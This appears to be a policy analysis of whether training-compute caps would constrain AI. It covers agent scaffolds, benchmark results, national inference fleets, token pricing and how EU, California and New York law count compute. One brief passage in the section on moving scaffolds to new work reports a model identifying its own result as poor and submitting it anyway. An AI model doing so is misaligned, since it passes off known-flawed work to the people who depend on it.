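Missing knowledge limits repeated sampling, just as it limits RL. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing an answer, a hundred attempts raise its chance of success to only one in ten thousand. Longer reasoning may help if the answer follows from things the model knows, but it can't supply an experimental result that is missing from the training data. A search tool might find that result, but it would help by giving the model new information rather than more computation.

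Many valuable questions have no checker. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model at test time to propose research ideas. Such ideas have no correct answer to compare against, so the reward was higher for ideas that differed more from related published work. A mistaken idea can also earn a high reward, so a state that used more computation this way might get ideas that are more unusual but no better.

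## What agent software adds to the same weights

Extra computation helps most when errors show up early, but a language model only takes in and produces text, so it can't run a test or open a file to look for them. It also loses access to whatever no longer fits in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. The scaffold runs the tests, opens the files and stores earlier text for the model, without changing its weights.

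### The loop and its parts

Nearly every scaffold is built around a loop. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends everything back. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the budget runs out.

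*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical software task for such an agent, which is to make vuls, a security scanner, list the applications installed on a Mac. The model might begin by searching for the code that lists software on other systems. The scaffold runs the search and returns the matching files. The model reads them, writes new code and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the error message goes into the record and the model tries another edit. When the model stops, the scaffold saves its changes, and a grader applies them to a clean copy of the project and runs tests the model has never seen.

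A scaffold can check work only against written requirements. In one hidden test, the scanner could not read the name of an application stored as Sample.app, and the right answer was "Sample". Agents answered "Sample.app" or copied an error message, and every run failed. More testing would not have helped, because the instructions never mentioned removing ".app". After Dan and colleagues added that requirement, all five systems they tested solved the task. Checking seems to help when the requirements are clear. For three open-weight models, running tests after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success.

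More elaborate scaffolds add parts to this loop. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, started from mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line, and added one part at a time. They tested each version on 200 tasks in which the agent experiments with a finished program and then writes its own version from scratch. The table shows the change in percentage points from starting scores of 42.9 for Qwen3.7-Max and 45.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

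| Added part | What it does | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | Separate commands to find, read, write and edit files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Task-specific sub-agents | Copies of the model, each with a fresh record, that study the original program, compare the new one with it or review the result | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Context compression | Moves long outputs to files and summarises older parts of the record | −4.9 | −3.9 |
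| All parts together | | +7.4 | +6.2 |

A to-do list and a library of guides that the model could open when needed gave smaller gains. Sub-agents with general roles such as "architecture design" lowered the scores.

The full version helped partly by changing how much the agents explored. On one task, the basic scaffold ran the original program 133 times and its copy passed 25% of the tests, while the full version ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. On another, the basic scaffold ran the original 3 times and its copy passed 62%, while the full version ran the original 45 times and its copy passed 75%.

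### Changing only the scaffold

The most dramatic comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that an agent must learn to play without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's leading model, at maximum reasoning effort, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 98.6% with one that used OpenAI's own context management. The second harness also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000. With that harness, the model scored 99.9% at a different reasoning setting.

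The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with the official harness, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before each move and lost access to its earliest moves as the record grew. Keeping the reasoning and adding summaries raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

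Summaries helped in these games, probably because the harness would otherwise have discarded the oldest material. They hurt in Hu and colleagues' experiment, probably because the full record of a programming task usually fitted in the context window, so a summary could only lose detail.

Much of Astra's gain therefore came from removing a handicap. A state running an open-weight model on its own computers could avoid the same handicap because it could see and keep all of the model's reasoning. Strands Agents claims that its open-source harness produced an even larger improvement for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is the developer's own result.

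Tools can also make a large difference. A joint post by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind shows that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without them, with the same training compute.

Studies that include open-weight models find smaller effects, and they disagree about how small. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models on 100 software bugs, twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one retried failed tool calls and selected which parts of the record to show the model. The full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. These are the percentages of bugs fixed:

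| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness, the agent software around a model, often matters more than the model on long tasks. In their tests, changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model. But they picked three models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, and their minimal harness lacked features that most working products have. Both choices make the harness look more important relative to the model.

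Dan and colleagues found almost the opposite with three scaffolds that people use. Across 642 tasks, results varied between scaffolds by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3, and 7.5 for Inkling, a weaker open model. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement, but GLM-5.3 was just as steady on the 51 hardest tasks, solving 43 or 44 in each scaffold.

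The research organisation METR (2026) also found little benefit from commercial scaffolds. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in METR's simplest loop as in Claude Code, and GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's scaffold. But METR's tasks allow no human input, and people usually supervise the commercial products as they work.

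These results suggest that a state would gain a lot by replacing a poor scaffold with a competent one, and much less by refining a competent one. The choice among competent scaffolds can still affect how many tokens a model uses. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one of Dan and colleagues' scaffolds and 2.6 million in another. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses and found that each harness had its own typical failures, whichever model it ran. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but the paper reports differences of up to 40 times in tokens per solved task.

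### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic estimates of compute-equivalent gain, which puts scaffolds and training runs on the same scale. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it, then:

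compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

GPT-3.5 in a scaffold called LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a set of short programming problems. LATS searches through possible programs, tests them and has the model reflect on its failures. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, which implies that LATS helped more on these problems than a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

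LATS also used about 80 times as much inference compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, that increase alone would improve performance about as much as 20 times more training compute, so the scaffold's structure may have added little beyond a way to use the extra inference.

Most of the other enhancements surveyed had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. Teaching a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools produced a gain of more than 20 on mathematics and factual questions, but did not significantly improve translation, even though one of the tools was a translator.

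Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single figure. Their measure also doesn't work when a model can't do a task at all without the scaffold, because there is no baseline. A gain of 10 on one benchmark is less valuable than ten times more pretraining, which improves many skills at once.

Later work confirms that scaffolds can matter a great deal, but it hasn't produced a single updated figure. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used public results for 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. In the best cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, which they equate to roughly two years of falling AI prices. The choice of scaffold also explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the choice of model did. But most of their comparisons were with one general-purpose scaffold,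 so any weakness in it would make the others look better.

In Hu and colleagues' figures from a public leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 52.8% of bugs with mini-SWE-agent and 66.4% with OpenHands, a fuller scaffold. Its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, fixed 64.9% with mini-SWE-agent. Switching to OpenHands therefore raised the score about as much as switching to the newer model. With Claude 4 Sonnet, however, OpenHands added only 5.5 points.

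### Why some models gain more than others

Strong models may gain less from a scaffold on familiar tasks because they already do what it would prompt them to do. Hu and colleagues compared OpenCode, a full-featured scaffold, with mini-SWE-agent on ordinary bug fixes. OpenCode's advantage was 6 points with the weakest Qwen model they tested, 2.7 points with the strongest, and less than 1 point with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

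Very weak models don't benefit much either. The original DeepSeek-R1 gained little from OpenCode and stopped after an average of 9 steps, compared with 75 for the later DeepSeek-V3.1. On the harder task of writing whole programs, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. A scaffold therefore seems to help most when a task is hard for the model but the model can still use the tools well.

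This may be why Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that the effect of scaffolds did not generally decline as models became more capable. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds when answering research questions that require browsing and reading files, but on the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, more than it changed that of the less capable Sonnet 4.6. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools, so the scaffolds' structure may not explain the whole gap.

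A scaffold built for one kind of work can lower a model's performance on another. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested models on electrical engineering problems in OpenCode and in Aider, a harness for editing code. GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 in OpenCode but 0.44 in Aider, while Kimi K2.5 fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. Adding structure doesn't always help either. METR saw Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, follow a four-step plan to the end, identify the result as poor and submit it anyway.

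A state that moves a scaffold to new work should therefore expect smaller gains than the published ones. For instance, Hu and colleagues' most useful sub-agents compared a new program with an existing one, but few real projects already have a finished version of the program the agent is supposed to write.

### Training inside the harness

A harness added after training changes only what the model reads. The model has to work out how each tool behaves from a short description, and it may fall back on habits it learned with other tools. If developers run RL inside the harness, the model practices with the real tools, and training reinforces the action sequences that succeed. The model can learn when to run a test, what to write down and when to call a sub-agent.

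OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the record, which helps explain why they did so badly when a harness removed that reasoning. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained in its own harness, beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when all three ran there. Both rivals did better than Composer when they ran in their own developers' harnesses. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark. They suggest that developing a model and its scaffold together could produce such an advantage, but their data can't show whether Anthropic already benefits from this.

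None of these comparisons separates the effect of training in the harness from the quality of the harness. METR's result for Opus 4.5 also suggests that the advantage doesn't appear on every kind of task. A state with open weights could do this training itself, but the RL would count toward any limit on post-training.

### What this means for a cap

Writing and running a scaffold takes no training compute, so a limit on training FLOP can't restrict it. Scaffolds are also easy to copy. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of Dan and colleagues' tasks using mini-SWE-agent, which its developers describe as a 100-line program. A company that keeps its scaffold secret may still lose control of it, as Anthropic did when it accidentally leaked Claude Code's scaffold in March 2026. Fine-tuning a model to use new tools would count toward a cap, but some of the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed needed only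 about 0.01% of the original training compute. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that would be about 10^21 FLOP, or 1% of MIRI's post-training limit.

Even if every major state accepted a cap on training runs, better scaffolds could keep raising what existing models can do, though Gundlach and colleagues can't tell how much room for improvement is left.

If some states stayed outside the cap, their developers could use the same scaffolds on stronger models. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' test, the full harness raised Kimi K2.6 from 52% to 60.5%, above GPT-5.4's 55% in the minimal harness. But the full harness also raised GPT-5.4 to 63.5%, so it kept its 3-point lead over Kimi. GLM-5.1 did overtake GPT-5.4, but a 2-point difference on 100 tasks could easily be chance. A capped state gains on its rivals only if it finds a scaffold that they aren't using or that suits its own model unusually well. The two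 settings that helped GPT-5.6 Sol so much on ARC-AGI-3 would not give a state this advantage, because OpenAI already uses them in ChatGPT and Codex.

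## National inference capacity in place of frontier pretraining

Anyone can copy a scaffold, but running millions of agents inside one takes a great many chips. A cap on training runs does not limit how many chips a state owns or how it uses them with existing models. A state with a large stock of chips could therefore run downloaded models on a national scale instead of pretraining a new one.

### What 100,000 chips could do

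Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Suppose a state has 100,000 of them and a model with 32 billion active parameters, the size of Kimi K2.6. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so the fleet peaks at 10^20. Each token takes 6.4 × 10^10 operations, leaving out attention. If the chips reach 5% of their peak:

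0.05 × 10^20 / (6.4 × 10^10) ≈ 78 million tokens per second

At 20% utilisation, the fleet would process about 310 million tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users find acceptable. At that speed, the fleet could run 2.2 million agents at once at 5% utilisation, or 8.9 million at 20%.

Real output depends heavily on how much text each agent has to read. Epoch AI estimated what all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI (2026) puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Scaling Epoch AI's results down to 100,000 gives:

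| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Agents at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 (general use) | 290 million | 8.3 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 (typical coding agent) | 88 million | 2.5 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 (long agent session) | 7 million | 210,000 |

The last row is probably too low for a well-run agent, because Epoch AI assumes that the chips reprocess the whole input for each request. An agent in the middle of a task can keep most of its earlier text in memory.

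Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about a million output tokens per working day. At the middle rate in the table, the fleet could supply that much to 7.6 million people. Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers $300 worth of tokens a day, which the fleet could supply to about 300,000 people.

A fleet of this size is expensive but not unusual. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of electricity supply for computing and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

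### Why memory usually limits generation

A utilisation of 5 to 20% sounds wasteful, but it follows from the way a model writes. For each new token, the chips must fetch the active weights from memory, and then they do only two operations with each weight. Stored as 4-bit numbers, 32 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second and do 7.2 × 10^17 four-bit operations a second, so for one token:

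reading the weights: 16 × 10^9 / (576 × 10^12) ≈ 28 microseconds

doing the arithmetic: 6.4 × 10^10 / (7.2 × 10^17) ≈ 0.09 microseconds

Reading takes about 300 times as long. If the rack served a single user, its arithmetic units would sit idle nearly all the time.

Operators therefore serve hundreds of users together, so that one read of the weights can produce a token for each of them. But the chips also have to read each user's key-value cache, which stores results from earlier tokens for use in attention. For Kimi K2.6, the cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens, from about 280 megabytes at 8,500 tokens to about 4 gigabytes at 128,000. The chips reread a user's whole cache for every token they generate for that user, and serving more users together doesn't reduce the amount of cache they read per token.

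Chips process all of a prompt's tokens at once, so arithmetic limits how fast they can read it. Generation leaves some arithmetic capacity spare, which operators use to start on the next prompts. Epoch AI calculates that adding users raises a rack's total output until about 870 users share it if prompts are 8,000 tokens long, or 130 if they are 25,000 tokens long. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits the whole job. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the resulting trade-off between cost and speed. A state that runs agents overnight can accept slower generation and get more tokens from the same chips.

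FLOP counts are therefore a poor measure of national inference capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the same research, one GB300 can do as much agent work as eight H200s, though its advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller. These figures are modelled, and the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output in a check with Kimi K3. Still, a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents of older chips should expect considerably less than the table shows.

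### The same fleet can train

If the state switched its fleet to training and reached 30% of peak speed:

10^25 / (0.3 × 10^20) ≈ 330,000 seconds, or about four days

A run at the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would take about nine hours if the chips were close together and connected by fast links, as pretraining requires. Ord points out that inference is much easier to spread over many sites, so a state could build a fleet of chips for inference that was poorly suited to pretraining.

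Such a fleet would still suit RL, because most of RL's chip-time goes to generating attempts. Cursor generated attempts for Composer 2 in clusters on two continents. If half of Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours went to RL, the same amount of RL would occupy the example fleet for 51 days. A cap on training runs that doesn't restrict the fleet would therefore leave the state with the hardware for large-scale RL. MIRI's separate limit on post-training would forbid a run that large, but only a limit on chips would make it infeasible, because the state would already have the chips and could download the base model.

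### Paying once and paying at every use

A developer pays for pretraining once, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. At $2 per chip-hour, the fleet would cost $1.75 billion a year to run. MIRI prices DeepSeek V4 Pro's training compute at about $10 million, which would run the fleet for about two days. At 5% utilisation, the fleet would process 45 trillion tokens in about a week. Running a model of Kimi K2's size on that many tokens takes about as much compute as pretraining it.

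Whether inference is a cheap substitute for pretraining depends on the number of tasks. Suppose a state has a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and gives it 100 times its usual inference, a million tokens per task instead of 10,000. By Ord's rough rule of 0.7, that is worth 25 times more pretraining. The alternative is a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with perhaps five times as many active parameters, that answers in 10,000 tokens:

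extra pretraining: 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

extra inference per task: 6.4 × 10^16 − 0.3 × 10^16 ≈ 6.1 × 10^16 FLOP

break-even: 2.4 × 10^25 / (6.1 × 10^16) ≈ 390 million tasks

The smaller model uses less total compute if it handles fewer than 390 million tasks. A government is likely to pursue far fewer research problems or software flaws than that in this way. But at 5% utilisation, the fleet would complete 390 million tasks in about two months, so for everyday use across a whole country, the larger model would soon use less total compute. The exact threshold means little because the 0.7 rule fails on many tasks, as the tests of medical advice showed.

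### How fast the price falls

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In its example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach roughly 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year.

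Several improvements contribute to this fall in price. Smaller models can match older large ones, often by learning from their reasoning. Models also reach answers in fewer tokens, software reduces the cost of each token, and new chips make computation cheaper. Epoch AI earlier found that prices fell by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the test, but it now considers that evidence weaker because the analysis left out reasoning models. Even the newer estimate may be too high, since models distilled from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. The fall may also slow if there is a size below which models can't be good general agents.

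What a user pays for a completed task can behave quite differently:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Kimi K2.6's output tokens cost $4 per million in Moonshot's own service, against about $30 for GPT-5.5. If Kimi needed 2 million tokens per attempt and succeeded 25% of the time, a completed task would cost $32. If GPT-5.5 needed 600,000 and succeeded 75% of the time, it would cost $24. (The token counts and success rates are invented, and the sum leaves out input tokens.)

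In 2026 tests, Vats and Golev found that the same model could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another, at the same price per token. In tests the same year, Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at $0.07 for Composer 2.5 and $4.10 for Claude Opus 4.7, although their scores were close.

Harder tasks also need more tokens. AISI's early results suggest that a task that takes a person a week needs billions of tokens. A billion tokens would cost $4,000 at Kimi K2.6's output price, although most would be input tokens, which are cheaper. A state that keeps moving to longer tasks as models improve may see its total bill rise even as the price of last year's tasks falls sharply.

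Scarcity could push prices up too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand may be growing about tenfold. The demand figures are uncertain because they mix small and large models. If they are roughly right, buyers of tokens from the largest models will pay more. A state with its own chips would have some protection from the increase.

### Who has the chips

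Since 2022, 72% of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Applying those shares to the world stock of 17.1 million gives a rough idea of the size of each national fleet:

| | Share of compute since 2022 | H100-equivalents | Example fleets of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 12.3 million | 123 |
| China | about 10% | 1.7 million | 17 |
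| All other states | about 18% | 3.1 million | 31 |

The totals are already much larger, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The totals also show where chips are, not who controls them. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that wanted a national fleet would have to buy chips, rent them or take control of private ones.

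Estimates for China vary more than the table suggests. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips bought, smuggled, made at home and rented abroad, and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. A companion ChinaTalk article reached the same number by estimating how much computation Chinese AI services need. The agreement offers limited reassurance because the companion estimate depends on a guess that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, including about a million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Rented chips and growth during 2026 account for much of the difference from the table.

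China's own production is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to only 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output by the same measure. The main obstacle is that US export controls limit China's access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that generation depends on. Huawei is fitting half of this year's chips with slower memory and intends them for reading prompts. Its Ascend 950DT has about half an H100's arithmetic speed but similar memory bandwidth. It should therefore be better at generation than its H100-equivalent rating implies, though Huawei's less mature software may cancel the advantage.

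China's access to foreign chips depends on decisions in Washington. Since January the United States has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions, although TIME reported that Chinese customs officials at first blocked the imports. On 16 November the US government also restricted rented compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. ChinaTalk also doubts that the US Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

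The remaining 18% is spread thinly. Epoch AI's survey of large AI clusters up to May 2025 described Germany, Japan and France as marginal. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta* (2025) reports an Oxford analysis that found only 33 countries had data centres able to train or run AI models. Most of these countries would have to import chips to build the example fleet. The November rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

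### Whether open weights still matter

Ord argues from this uneven distribution that inference scaling makes open weights less important. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the ability that came from pretraining, but for ability that comes from 100 times more inference, users must supply the extra compute every time they run the model. A state with few chips could download the model but could not run it at its full ability for many people, because a hundredfold increase in inference per task cuts the number of tasks that a fixed number of chips can handle to a hundredth.

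Ord first wrote that inference scaling could make open weights "much less valuable", but by October expected it only to "somewhat reduce" their benefits and risks (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). The later version adds that some risks of misuse could increase, because a user with only a few important tasks can afford a lot of inference on each one. Such a user might be someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, or a government looking for a flaw in a rival's software.

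If prices keep falling as Epoch AI estimates, a shortage of chips will delay the benefits of open weights but not remove them. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, which would offset a hundredfold burden in two to three years. A state that could not afford to run a model widely in 2026 might do so easily in 2029.

That reply works best if every major state accepts a cap and frontier models stop improving. Even then, prices would probably fall more slowly, because part of the fall comes from better base models and new chips. If some states keep training, Ord's argument applies again to each new generation of models. A state with few chips can eventually afford what the leaders could do two or three years earlier, but the leaders also benefit from lower prices and by then have moved on to more expensive tasks.

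### When many copies equal a stronger model

Suppose a stronger model solves a task with probability p_s in one attempt, and a weaker one with probability p_w. If the attempts are independent and a perfect checker picks out the successes, the weaker model needs this many attempts to match it:

k = log(1 − p_s) / log(1 − p_w)

A model that succeeds 20% of the time needs eight attempts to match one attempt by a model that succeeds 80% of the time. Eight attempts at Kimi K2.6's price would cost slightly more than one attempt at GPT-5.5's price if every attempt used the same number of tokens. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 160 attempts.

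Running more copies of a model also helps when a job divides into many separate pieces that the weaker model can already do, such as translating a large archive or checking thousands of programs for a familiar kind of flaw. A state with twice as many copies finishes about twice as fast, and a stronger model has an advantage only on the pieces that the weaker one gets wrong. Extra copies help much less with a research project whose steps must be done in order.

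A shortage of chips compounds the disadvantage of needing extra attempts. According to the table, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If a Chinese model needed eight attempts where an American one needed one, and each attempt used the same compute, China could complete about 1/56 as many such tasks as the United States.

Inference capacity is therefore most useful as a substitute for frontier pretraining in states that already have large fleets. The United States could accept a cap on training and still run more agents than any other country. China has strong open models and enough chips for dozens of the example fleets, but its position depends partly on chips it has to rent or import. A middle-sized state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could give AI agents to much of its skilled workforce, using models that others had trained.

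States with very few chips can still use them on selected problems. A foreign data centre can offer Chinese companies up to 760 H100s without triggering the new licence rule. At 5% utilisation, even that many chips could run about 17,000 agents at once. That is too few to serve a large economy, but it could be enough for a sustained search for software flaws, where tests can quickly confirm a success.

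## What laws and draft treaties count today

The EU AI Act and the laws in California and New York that use compute thresholds impose duties on developers but don't forbid any training. Only the proposed treaties would make a training run illegal because of its size.

The laws still matter for designing a cap, because their drafters had to decide which compute to count toward the total. In the table, "not specified" means the text sets a total without mentioning that kind of compute.

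| Instrument and threshold (FLOP) | Pretraining | Fine-tuning and RL | Synthetic data | Distillation | Inherited base | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the data are public | Student's training, but not the teacher's | Yes | No |
| California SB 53, 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Yes for the model, probably not for the developer | No |
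| New York RAISE Act as amended, 10^26 | Yes | As in California | Not specified | Clause removed | As in California | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked), 10^26 | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Student's training only | No, for models older than the treaty | No |

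### The European Union's cumulative count

The EU has the most detailed rules. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes compute used for pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in that total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

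The Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if the developer discards some of that data. A developer who generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. The Commission doesn't mention RL rollouts by name, but rollouts are also private text that a model generates for training, so the same rule probably covers them.

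Developers may leave out compute spent on generating public synthetic data, testing the model, or running experiments whose only product is what the staff learned. The same goes for training auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in RL, and training a teacher for distillation. In the earlier example of distillation from 600,000 reasoning traces, a developer would count about 4 × 10^20 FLOP for generating the traces and 1.2 × 10^21 for training the student, but not the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train a teacher like DeepSeek-V3.

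Inherited weights get the opposite treatment. A developer who starts from an existing model has to add that model's training compute to its own. However, an outsider who modifies a model owes duties under the Act only if the law regards the outsider as the modified model's "provider". The Commission's test for this is:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

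Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.9 × 10^24. An outsider who repeated R1-Zero's RL on Kimi would stay far below that third. Cursor probably passed it with Composer 2, since even the lower estimates, based on chip-time, start at about 2 × 10^24. It is less clear whether Composer 2 also passed the 10^25 threshold. Its total compute, including the base model, is about 2.3 × 10^25 if Cursor measured compute in FLOP, but only 8 to 9 × 10^24 if it measured chip-time.

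The Commission chose a proportion because training a large model on a given text takes more compute than training a small one. Under a fixed limit, someone modifying a large model would reach the limit after less data. If an outside developer can neither learn nor estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed limit applies instead, of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for others. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would reach the threshold, but expected more to do so as the compute used for modifications grew.

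For models below the systemic-risk level, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. An outsider applying the one-third test to RL might therefore count the operations used to train on tokens but not those used to generate them. Under the usual estimate of 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, that would include only three quarters of the compute.

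The two tests can also give different answers for the same model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold. If an outsider added 4% more compute, the total would pass the threshold, but the addition would be far below a third of the original compute. It is unclear who, if anyone, would then owe the extra duties.

Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk on other grounds. Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to stay below the threshold, because above it they lose an exemption from some of the Act's transparency duties.

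The Act imposes duties on those who place a model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this broadly enough to include internal use that affects people's rights. But a government that trained a model only for secret research might have no duties under the Act, though a treaty cap would apply to it directly.

### California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold and a hundred times the proposed cap. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving compute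 from pretraining to RL.

The duties, however, fall on "frontier developers", who must themselves have used or planned to use that much compute. Suppose an outsider adds 2 × 10^25 operations of RL to an open base model that took 9 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model. On the plainest reading, the outsider is still not a frontier developer, because it used only a fifth of the threshold itself. Composer 2.5 would not raise this issue, since even the highest estimate of its total compute, about 4 × 10^25, is below the threshold.

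Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. From January 2027, a state agency will review the definitions every year and must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The legislature recognised that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

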